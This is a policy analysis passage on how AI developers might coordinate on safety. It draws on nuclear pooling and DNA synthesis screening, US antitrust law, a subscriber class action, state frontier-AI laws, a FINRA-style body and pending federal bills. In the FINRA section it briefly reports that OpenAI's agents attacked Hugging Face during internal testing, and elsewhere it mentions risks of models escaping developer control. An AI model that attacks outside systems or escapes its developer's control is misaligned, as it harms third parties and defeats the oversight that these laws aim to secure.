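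A similar rule for AI would give developers a reason to inspect one another. Suppose five developers had to split the cost of any accident equally, and an accident cost $10 billion. Cutting one developer's yearly chance of an accident by a percentage point would then save each of the others $20 million a year on average. The rule would also weaken each developer's incentive to be careful, because a developer would pay only $2 billion for an accident it caused. Pooling the cost makes sense only if the group can inspect its members and punish the careless ones.

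There are as few frontier developers as nuclear operators, and a single accident at one could badly hurt the others. But the United States has no AI regulator that can shut a developer down on safety grounds, and developers do not share the cost of one another's accidents. Developers also compete much harder than utilities did, and can lose users the same day they withdraw a model. In INPO's early years, most utilities had local monopolies and regulated prices, so a company could close a reactor for repairs without losing customers to another utility.

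### Gene synthesis and the suppliers that don't screen

Companies that make DNA to order can refuse to supply parts of a dangerous virus. They compare each order with known pathogens and toxins, and investigate the customer if they find a match. *The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies* (Epstein, Williams and Sharkey, 2026) traces the practice to 2002, when scientists synthesised poliovirus. In the mid-2000s, private groups developed screening software for voluntary use. Many suppliers later joined the International Gene Synthesis Consortium, which has long estimated that its members account for about 80 per cent of world capacity.

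Even if most DNA suppliers screen their orders, an attacker needs only one that doesn't. ChinaTalk's *How the US and China Can Cooperate on AI Biorisk* puts China's share of the world's suppliers at about 34 per cent and warns that customers could avoid American rules by ordering elsewhere. Screening costs money and delays orders, so a supplier that skips it may win business from one that doesn't. Gammack, who heads a DNA company, makes this complaint in *It's Not Safe to Leave Biosecurity to the Honor System* and wants the government to regulate his industry. In June 2026 Altman, Amodei and Hassabis were among those who signed an open letter asking the United States to make screening compulsory.

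NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* describes a White House policy, issued on 5 November 2026, that uses research funding as the inducement. Anyone who receives federal funding for life sciences must buy synthetic DNA and RNA, and the benchtop machines that make them, only from certified suppliers. To be certified, a supplier must screen every order of at least 50 nucleotides (the units of a DNA or RNA strand) with government-verified software, verify its customers, report suspicious orders and keep records for at least eight years. A buyer that breaks the rules can lose its funding immediately and be ineligible for up to five years. The policy takes full effect in October 2027.

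The penalty falls on buyers, but it should also give suppliers that want their business a reason to get certified. For example, if a supplier makes $4 million a year in profit from federally funded laboratories and screening costs it $1 million, it will apply for certification. A supplier that sells only to private customers gains nothing from certification, and the policy does not require it. NTI wants Congress to close this gap with a law that covers every supplier, and major American synthesis companies also support such a law.

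*美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026), which relays a report from *Science*, describes other weaknesses that biosecurity experts see. Kevin Esvelt of MIT worries that an attacker could order many short fragments from different suppliers and join them. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins points out that the policy applies only to new benchtop machines, so those already in laboratories remain open to misuse. The policy encourages but does not require manufacturers to offer trade-ins or buy back the old machines.

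Screening might still deter attackers who don't know which suppliers are careless. In *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain*, Monrad, Janika and Tessa (2026) want more than 80 per cent of suppliers to screen both orders and customers by 2030. They also want to keep attackers from finding out which suppliers would let an order through. If one supplier in five skips screening and an attacker picks at random, the order has an 80 per cent chance of reaching a supplier that screens it and may report the buyer. An attacker who knows which suppliers skip screening can avoid that risk.

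AI developers that refuse dangerous requests are in much the same position as DNA suppliers that do. Careful companies lose business to careless ones, and a single outsider can serve the people they turn away. Open-weight models resemble the benchtop machines already in laboratories, since new rules for sellers don't affect the copies people already have. But uncertainty protects the public less in AI. A DNA order takes time and requires a customer's details, whereas someone can put the same question to several chatbots in a few minutes, or run a downloaded model without anyone being alerted. Frontier developers also depend less on public money than university laboratories do, so a condition on federal funding would probably influence fewer of them.

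## What the law forbids, permits and compels

Developers that write a safety standard together, or jointly penalise a rival for ignoring it, risk breaking American antitrust law. Section 1 of the Sherman Act of 1890 prohibits agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. A developer that slows down on its own has made no agreement and is not liable under Section 1, but it may be liable if it slows down because its rivals have promised to do the same.

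Conditional commitments are therefore legally risky. "I will if you will" is close to a contractual offer, and a rival that publicly accepts it gives a plaintiff evidence of an agreement.

### Four kinds of cooperation

The law firm Holland & Knight explains that courts judge agreements between competitors in two ways. Some are illegal "per se", which means the court does not ask whether they did any good. Price fixing is the standard example. Another is a "naked" limit on output, whose only purpose is to reduce competition. Courts judge most other agreements by the "rule of reason", weighing the benefits to competition against the harm. A company that loses a private suit normally pays three times the damage, and the plaintiffs can collect the whole sum from any one of the companies that took part.

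| What developers do together | Likely test | Legal risk |
|---|---|---|
| Share safety findings | Rule of reason | Low |
| Write a safety standard | Rule of reason | Fairly low, unless it shuts out a rival |
| Refuse to deal with a holdout | Depends on their market power | High if the holdout needs what they withhold |
| Agree to slow development | Possibly per se | High |

Of these, sharing safety findings carries the least legal risk. In 2014 the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) announced that companies could generally exchange technical information about cyberattacks. A legal analysis on Mondaq argues that the same reasoning covers reports of AI incidents, weaknesses in models and defenses against misuse. The risk rises when companies discuss training budgets or release dates.

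Standards are usually lawful too, but companies can abuse them. In 1980 American makers of steel conduit, the piping that protects electrical wires, recruited 230 people to join the association that wrote a fire-safety code and vote against a proposal to allow plastic conduit. The proposal lost by four votes. In *Allied Tube v. Indian Head* (1988), the Supreme Court ruled that one of the steel companies was not immune from a plastic manufacturer's lawsuit. If companies with closed models wrote a standard that ruled out open weights, they could expect a similar suit.

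A joint refusal to deal is the private penalty most likely to make a holdout adopt a standard, but the law restricts it most where it would work best. Under *Northwest Wholesale Stationers* (1985), such a boycott is illegal per se only if the group has market power or controls something the excluded company needs in order to compete. The Frontier Model Forum can probably withhold its reports from a company that fails its published criteria. Google, Microsoft and Amazon would take a much bigger legal risk if they agreed to deny computing power to a holdout, though any one of them could usually refuse on its own.

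An agreement to slow development is the hardest to defend under antitrust law. The National Society of Professional Engineers once banned its members from bidding against one another on price, arguing that cheap engineering would be dangerous. The Supreme Court rejected this defence in 1978, because a company cannot justify a restraint by claiming that competition itself is harmful. The argument for slowing AI development is uncomfortably similar. The law also treats innovation as a form of competition. In 1969 the Justice Department sued American carmakers for agreeing to hold back pollution controls, and they settled.

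Developers could reply that pacing would delay a dangerous technology, whereas the carmakers delayed a protective one. They could also argue that people buy more AI when they trust it, a kind of benefit the rule of reason allows. The form of the agreement would matter a good deal. Holland & Knight thinks a court would view companies more favorably if they invested jointly in safety research and set their own timetables than if they promised to slow down together.

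### What existing protections cover

The National Cooperative Research and Production Act gives limited protection to joint research, joint production and the writing of standards, but it does not make an unlawful agreement lawful. Courts must judge a qualifying venture by the rule of reason. If the partners notify the Justice Department and the FTC within 90 days of signing, they also owe only actual damages instead of triple damages if they lose a suit.

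The Act also excludes agreements that restrict a partner's other research, unless the restriction protects the venture's own confidential information. Five developers could therefore get protection for a joint laboratory that studied deceptive models, but not for a promise to slow their separate work on new models in the meantime. For standards, the Act protects the body that writes them if its procedures are open and balanced, but not the companies that take part.

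Companies can also ask the Justice Department for a business review. They describe their plan, and the department says whether it currently intends to challenge the plan. The answer does not bind state attorneys general or private plaintiffs, although courts may find an agency's guidance persuasive.

The Defense Production Act offers stronger protection. It lets the president sponsor voluntary agreements between competitors for national defence, and a company that follows one has a defence against antitrust claims. The government used this power to coordinate medical supplies during the COVID-19 pandemic in 2020. An agreement to pace AI development under the Act would need the president's support.

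### The subscribers' suit

On 18 September 2026, six days after Amodei published his proposal, four people who pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI (formerly xAI). Huamani (2026), in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*, reports that they filed in the federal court for the Northern District of California and want to represent paying subscribers nationwide. They claim that the companies agreed to slow down and that subscribers will get less for their money as a result.

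Much of the plaintiffs' evidence is public. Altman, Musk and Hassabis responded favourably to Amodei's essay the day it appeared. According to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI, and Google face antitrust lawsuit*, the plaintiffs say the coordination began with a July statement about competitive pressure, which is apparently the open letter by employees of frontier developers.

CBS News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal deal* quotes the plaintiffs' main argument, that the law does not let competitors "decide among themselves that competition is too dangerous". This is close to what the Supreme Court told the engineers. The plaintiffs do not claim that AI is safe, and their lead lawyer warned that it could kill everyone if private agreements between these companies control safety. They do not object to the companies asking the government for regulation,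 or even for an antitrust exemption.

The plaintiffs' case is weakest on whether the companies agreed to anything. A complaint has to contain facts that suggest an actual agreement, and similar behaviour is not enough. Altman's one specific promise was to admit evaluators, which OpenAI could do alone. Musk doubted that research would slow, and Anthropic told investors that its call for pacing did not describe its own timelines. These statements disappointed supporters of pacing but help the defence. If the companies later agreed on a common limit, such as the perplexity scores that OpenAI proposed in November, the plaintiffs' case would be much stronger.

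Suppose ten million subscribers pay $240 a year and a slowdown makes the service worth 5 per cent less to them. The damages are $120 million a year, or $360 million once tripled. A 10 per cent chance of losing in court then adds $36 million to the expected cost of slowing down together, but nothing to the cost of slowing down alone. A holdout pays none of this. Meta, for example, rejected pacing and is not a defendant.

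SpaceXAI tried to separate its case from those of the other defendants and to invoke arbitration. The plaintiffs opposed this on 27 October (Koenig, 2026, *AI Users Say SpaceXAI Can't Split, Arbitrate Slowdown Suit*). *SpaceXAI Can't Sever Claims In AI Antitrust Class Action* (Mathur-Ashton, 2026) reported on 16 November that the judge had refused to separate the case. The ruling leaves open whether any of the defendants broke the law.

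The same four companies now face a suit with the opposite aim. Tom's Guide's *A lawsuit could force OpenAI, Anthropic and Google to stop building* reports that in November four non-profits asked a California state court to stop OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta from developing or releasing new models, under the state's unfair competition law. The request is ambitious, but an order would bind Meta as well as the companies that favour pacing.

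### Whether developers need an exemption

In his September essay, Amodei asked the government for a "narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* describes AI companies approaching Congress and regulators about a broader exemption that would permit a coordinated slowdown. The two requests carry very different risks, and people who argue about "the exemption" often mean different requests.

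FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson said that "regulation plus antitrust exemption sure sounds like moat-digging", meaning that the leading companies would be protecting themselves from competition. Senator Josh Hawley said there was "no world" in which he would agree to an exemption for such powerful companies. Hanley and Rao call the request for an exemption "a ruse" in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (2026).

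Other critics think an exemption is unnecessary. Jonathan Kanter, who used to run the Justice Department's antitrust division, argues that the law does not prohibit legitimate cooperation on safety. Stanley Woodward, who now heads the division, offered a meeting to any frontier developer with a concern, and the department is reportedly considering new guidance. Miller, in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, sees more room for joint safety work than the debate suggests. Altman said OpenAI did not need to wait for an exemption to start building public confidence.

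In November the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) put the question to a group of antitrust experts. Most opposed an exemption but wanted guidance from the agencies. One said industries had long used safety as an excuse for standards that reduced competition. Another worried that accepting safety as a reason to suppress competition would invite many other excuses, and thought the engineers' case might forbid it anyway.

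The sceptics are probably right about threat reports, joint testing and shared research, which need guidance at most. Their argument is weaker for pacing, because subscribers could still sue even if the Justice Department approved a common limit on training. Only a statute can fully remove that risk, and some senators have been willing to write one. Gold (2026) reports in *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* that senators had secured a narrow exemption for AI companies in the annual defence bill earlier in 2026.

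Competitors can already lobby together for a law that slows them all down, because antitrust law generally does not apply to joint petitions to the government. Such a law would also do more about holdouts than an antitrust exemption would. An exemption would let willing developers cooperate, but the fifth developer in the five-developer example would still get 8 units for staying out and 5 for joining, so supporters of pacing would still need some way to change those payoffs.

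### How a law reaches the unwilling

A law can change developers' incentives because it applies to them whether or not they agree to it. Suppose legislators require all five developers to adopt the standard, and a developer that ignores the law has a 50% chance of being caught. Ignoring the law gains a developer 3 units, so a fine above 6 units makes compliance the better choice. All five then adopt the standard, and each gets 5 units.

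Legislation also removes the fifth developer's bargaining power, because legislators do not need its agreement. The willing developers no longer have to worry about losing customers to it, and they do not need an agreement among themselves that a court could punish. This is the best argument for legislation, and it is strongest for safeguards that work only when every developer has them.

The argument assumes that the law demands what the standard would have demanded. Current American laws mostly require developers to disclose things.

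| State | When it applies | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| California | Since January 2026 | Publish a safety framework and follow it; report critical incidents, normally within 15 days |
| New York | From January 2027 | Publish a safety framework; report incidents within 72 hours |
| Illinois | Audits begin in 2028 | Undergo an independent compliance audit every year |

Tam's *Emerging Frontier AI Safety Requirements* is the source for the dates and the Illinois audits. It also describes a narrower Connecticut law on whistleblowers and internal risk reporting. The California and New York laws target models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, ten times the level at which the EU presumes systemic risk. They impose their fullest duties on developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue. A smaller company with an equally capable model therefore has fewer duties, although California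 still requires it to report critical incidents.

These laws turn part of the Seoul pledge into a legal duty. A developer that did not publish its framework in 2025 risked some bad publicity, whereas a large developer that fails to publish one in California can be liable for up to $1 million per violation. New York's maximum is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Penalties of this size are enough to make a company publish a document, but would hardly be enough to make it adopt safeguards that cost $60 million a year.

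As in Seoul, developers choose their own thresholds. California can fine large developers for breaking their own frameworks, which makes their promises more credible but also gives their lawyers a reason to keep those promises vague. The Illinois audits should help expose companies that publish a framework and ignore it, though an auditor has little to check when a framework contains few firm commitments.

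### Capture, delay and developers abroad

Ferguson's moat argument is one version of the objection that large companies will capture the rules. A $10 million audit would cost a company with $10 billion in revenue 0.1 per cent of that revenue, but it would cost a company with $50 million in revenue 20 per cent. Exempting companies below a revenue threshold largely solves this problem, but it also exempts small companies with dangerous models.

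Large companies can also capture a law by keeping it lenient. Anthropic's proposal shows why it helps to separate this from capture that shuts out rivals. Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) describes a draft that the company has shared with members of Congress. It follows a framework that covers a developer of very large models only if its yearly AI revenue exceeds $500 million or its yearly spending on AI research exceeds $1 billion. Covered developers would have to test their models, publish safety plans, report incidents and submit to regular outside reviews. Small rivals would be exempt, so the draft seems unlikely to do much to shield large companies from competition.

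But the draft would make it hard for the government to stop a model. The Commerce Department would have to persuade a federal judge in Washington that the model posed a near-term risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or the model's escape from its developer's control. No other federal agency could suspend the model, and the bill would override some state laws. Anthropic may think these limits are necessary to pass a bill or to prevent officials from abusing the power, and the required reviews go beyond what California requires. But the draft would also apply to Anthropic, so the company benefits if models are hard to suspend.

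Lobbying can weaken a law much as a holdout weakens a voluntary standard. In 2024, California's legislature passed SB 1047, which would have required developers of the largest models to take precautions against catastrophic harm and be able to shut those models down. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed it, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. The law he signed a year later relies mainly on disclosure. New York's legislature approved fines of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones, but Governor Kathy Hochul had them reduced before she signed the bill.

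The companies may not have caused these changes, since both governors had their own worries about driving the industry away. The bargaining also differs from talks over a voluntary standard because a bill can pass over a developer's objections. A developer gets something like a veto only if it can persuade an official who has one. A governor or a president is therefore often the most useful person to lobby, as Zuckerberg, Musk and Huang found in August.

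Laws also take time. The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021 and could not enforce its rules on general-purpose models until August 2026. California's law took effect within about a year of its introduction, but it requires less. Legislators can reduce the delay by setting the duty in the statute and leaving the tests to a body that can revise them.

Foreign developers are harder to reach. A state or country can impose duties on any company that sells there, and can fine it if it has local assets. It can do little about a company that publishes its weights abroad and has no staff or customers within its borders. A law requiring models to refuse dangerous requests may therefore fail to reach the most important holdout. This gap matters less for containment, because a law that makes American developers control their own agents removes most of the risk those agents pose, whatever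 a laboratory in Beijing does.

### A FINRA for frontier AI

Some proposals combine the industry's expertise with the government's power to compel. Hassabis's plan of July 2026 is modeled on FINRA, which writes and enforces rules for more than 3,000 American brokerage firms. Federal law requires almost every firm that trades securities for the public to belong to FINRA. FINRA collects fees from its members, inspects them, and can fine or expel them. An expelled firm generally cannot do business with the public. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), a government agency, approves FINRA's rules and hears appeals against its penalties.

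To work as FINRA does, Hassabis's body for examining models before release would need a statute making membership a condition of releasing a frontier model, because Meta and xAI could otherwise stay out. It would also need an agency to approve its rules. Without one, leading developers could write tests that suited their own models, and an agreement between them on release conditions would raise the antitrust problems described above.

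The three executives who lobbied against the plan said it would give the leading laboratories too much power. That objection is more serious for a compulsory body than for a voluntary one, because unhappy members can't leave. A body for frontier AI might also have only six or eight members, each judging its direct rivals, whereas no single firm dominates an organisation with thousands. Organisers could reduce the danger by giving people from outside the industry a majority on the board, as FINRA does, and by having the body's own staff run the tests.

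The law also requires public supervision to be real. In 2024 a federal appeals court held that FINRA probably cannot expel a member before the SEC can review the decision, because a private organisation may not wield that much government power unchecked. If a body could block a model's release, its decisions would very likely need similar review. That would add delay, although a court could hardly object to a short pause while the supervising agency reviewed the evidence.

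FINRA's record also suggests that inspections have limits. Its predecessor examined Bernard Madoff's brokerage for years without discovering his fraud, which he ran through an investment advisory business largely outside the regulator's jurisdiction. An AI body that examined models only before release would have a comparable gap, because models can cause harm during internal testing, as when OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face.

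### Federal bills in December 2026

At the start of December, Congress had several AI bills to choose from but had not agreed on which to pass. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) describes the main ones.

| Proposal | What it would do |
|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | Require incident reports, independent audits and continuing safety assessments; let the Commerce Secretary restrict a model that presents an imminent catastrophic risk |
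| AI Kill Switch Act | Require developers to be able to shut their systems down; let the Homeland Security Secretary order a shutdown after certain catastrophic incidents |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | Ban the release of superintelligence; pause advanced development until a new federal agency exists |
| SAFE AI Act, part of Senator Mark Warner's framework | Create a federal process for testing and verifying models |

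The FRONTIER Act comes closest to a compulsory version of the White House Accord, but unlike the Accord, it would give an official the power to stop a model. Jay Obernolte, a Republican, introduced it in June, and it had 11 co-sponsors from both parties by mid-November. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites a Politico report that the Democrat Lori Trahan was rewriting the bill and might proceed without him. Her version would add audits of recursive self-improvement and override only state laws that are less strict.

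Whether federal law should override stricter state laws was still in dispute, according to the Associated Press' *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026). It is also an obvious bargaining point for developers. A company might support a modest federal law in exchange for ending stricter state ones, leaving it with fewer duties than before. Trahan's version would not allow that trade.

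Any bill that Congress has not passed by early January lapses, and its supporters must reintroduce it. Democrats will then have majorities of at least 259 to 173 in the House and 56 to 44 in the Senate. Most bills need 60 votes in the Senate to overcome a filibuster, so Democrats would need at least four Republican votes. Overriding a veto by Trump would take two-thirds of each chamber, which means about 31 House Republicans and 11 Republican senators if every Democrat voted in favour.

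Those numbers leave some chance of a binding federal law. Some Republicans have joined Democrats in proposing to slow AI down, and Nat Purser, whose institute campaigns for compulsory audits, told the Associated Press that she was more optimistic about a federal law than a year earlier. But Trump still prefers what he calls "self-policing". Unless many Republicans break with him, developers can avoid a binding federal standard as long as they keep his support.
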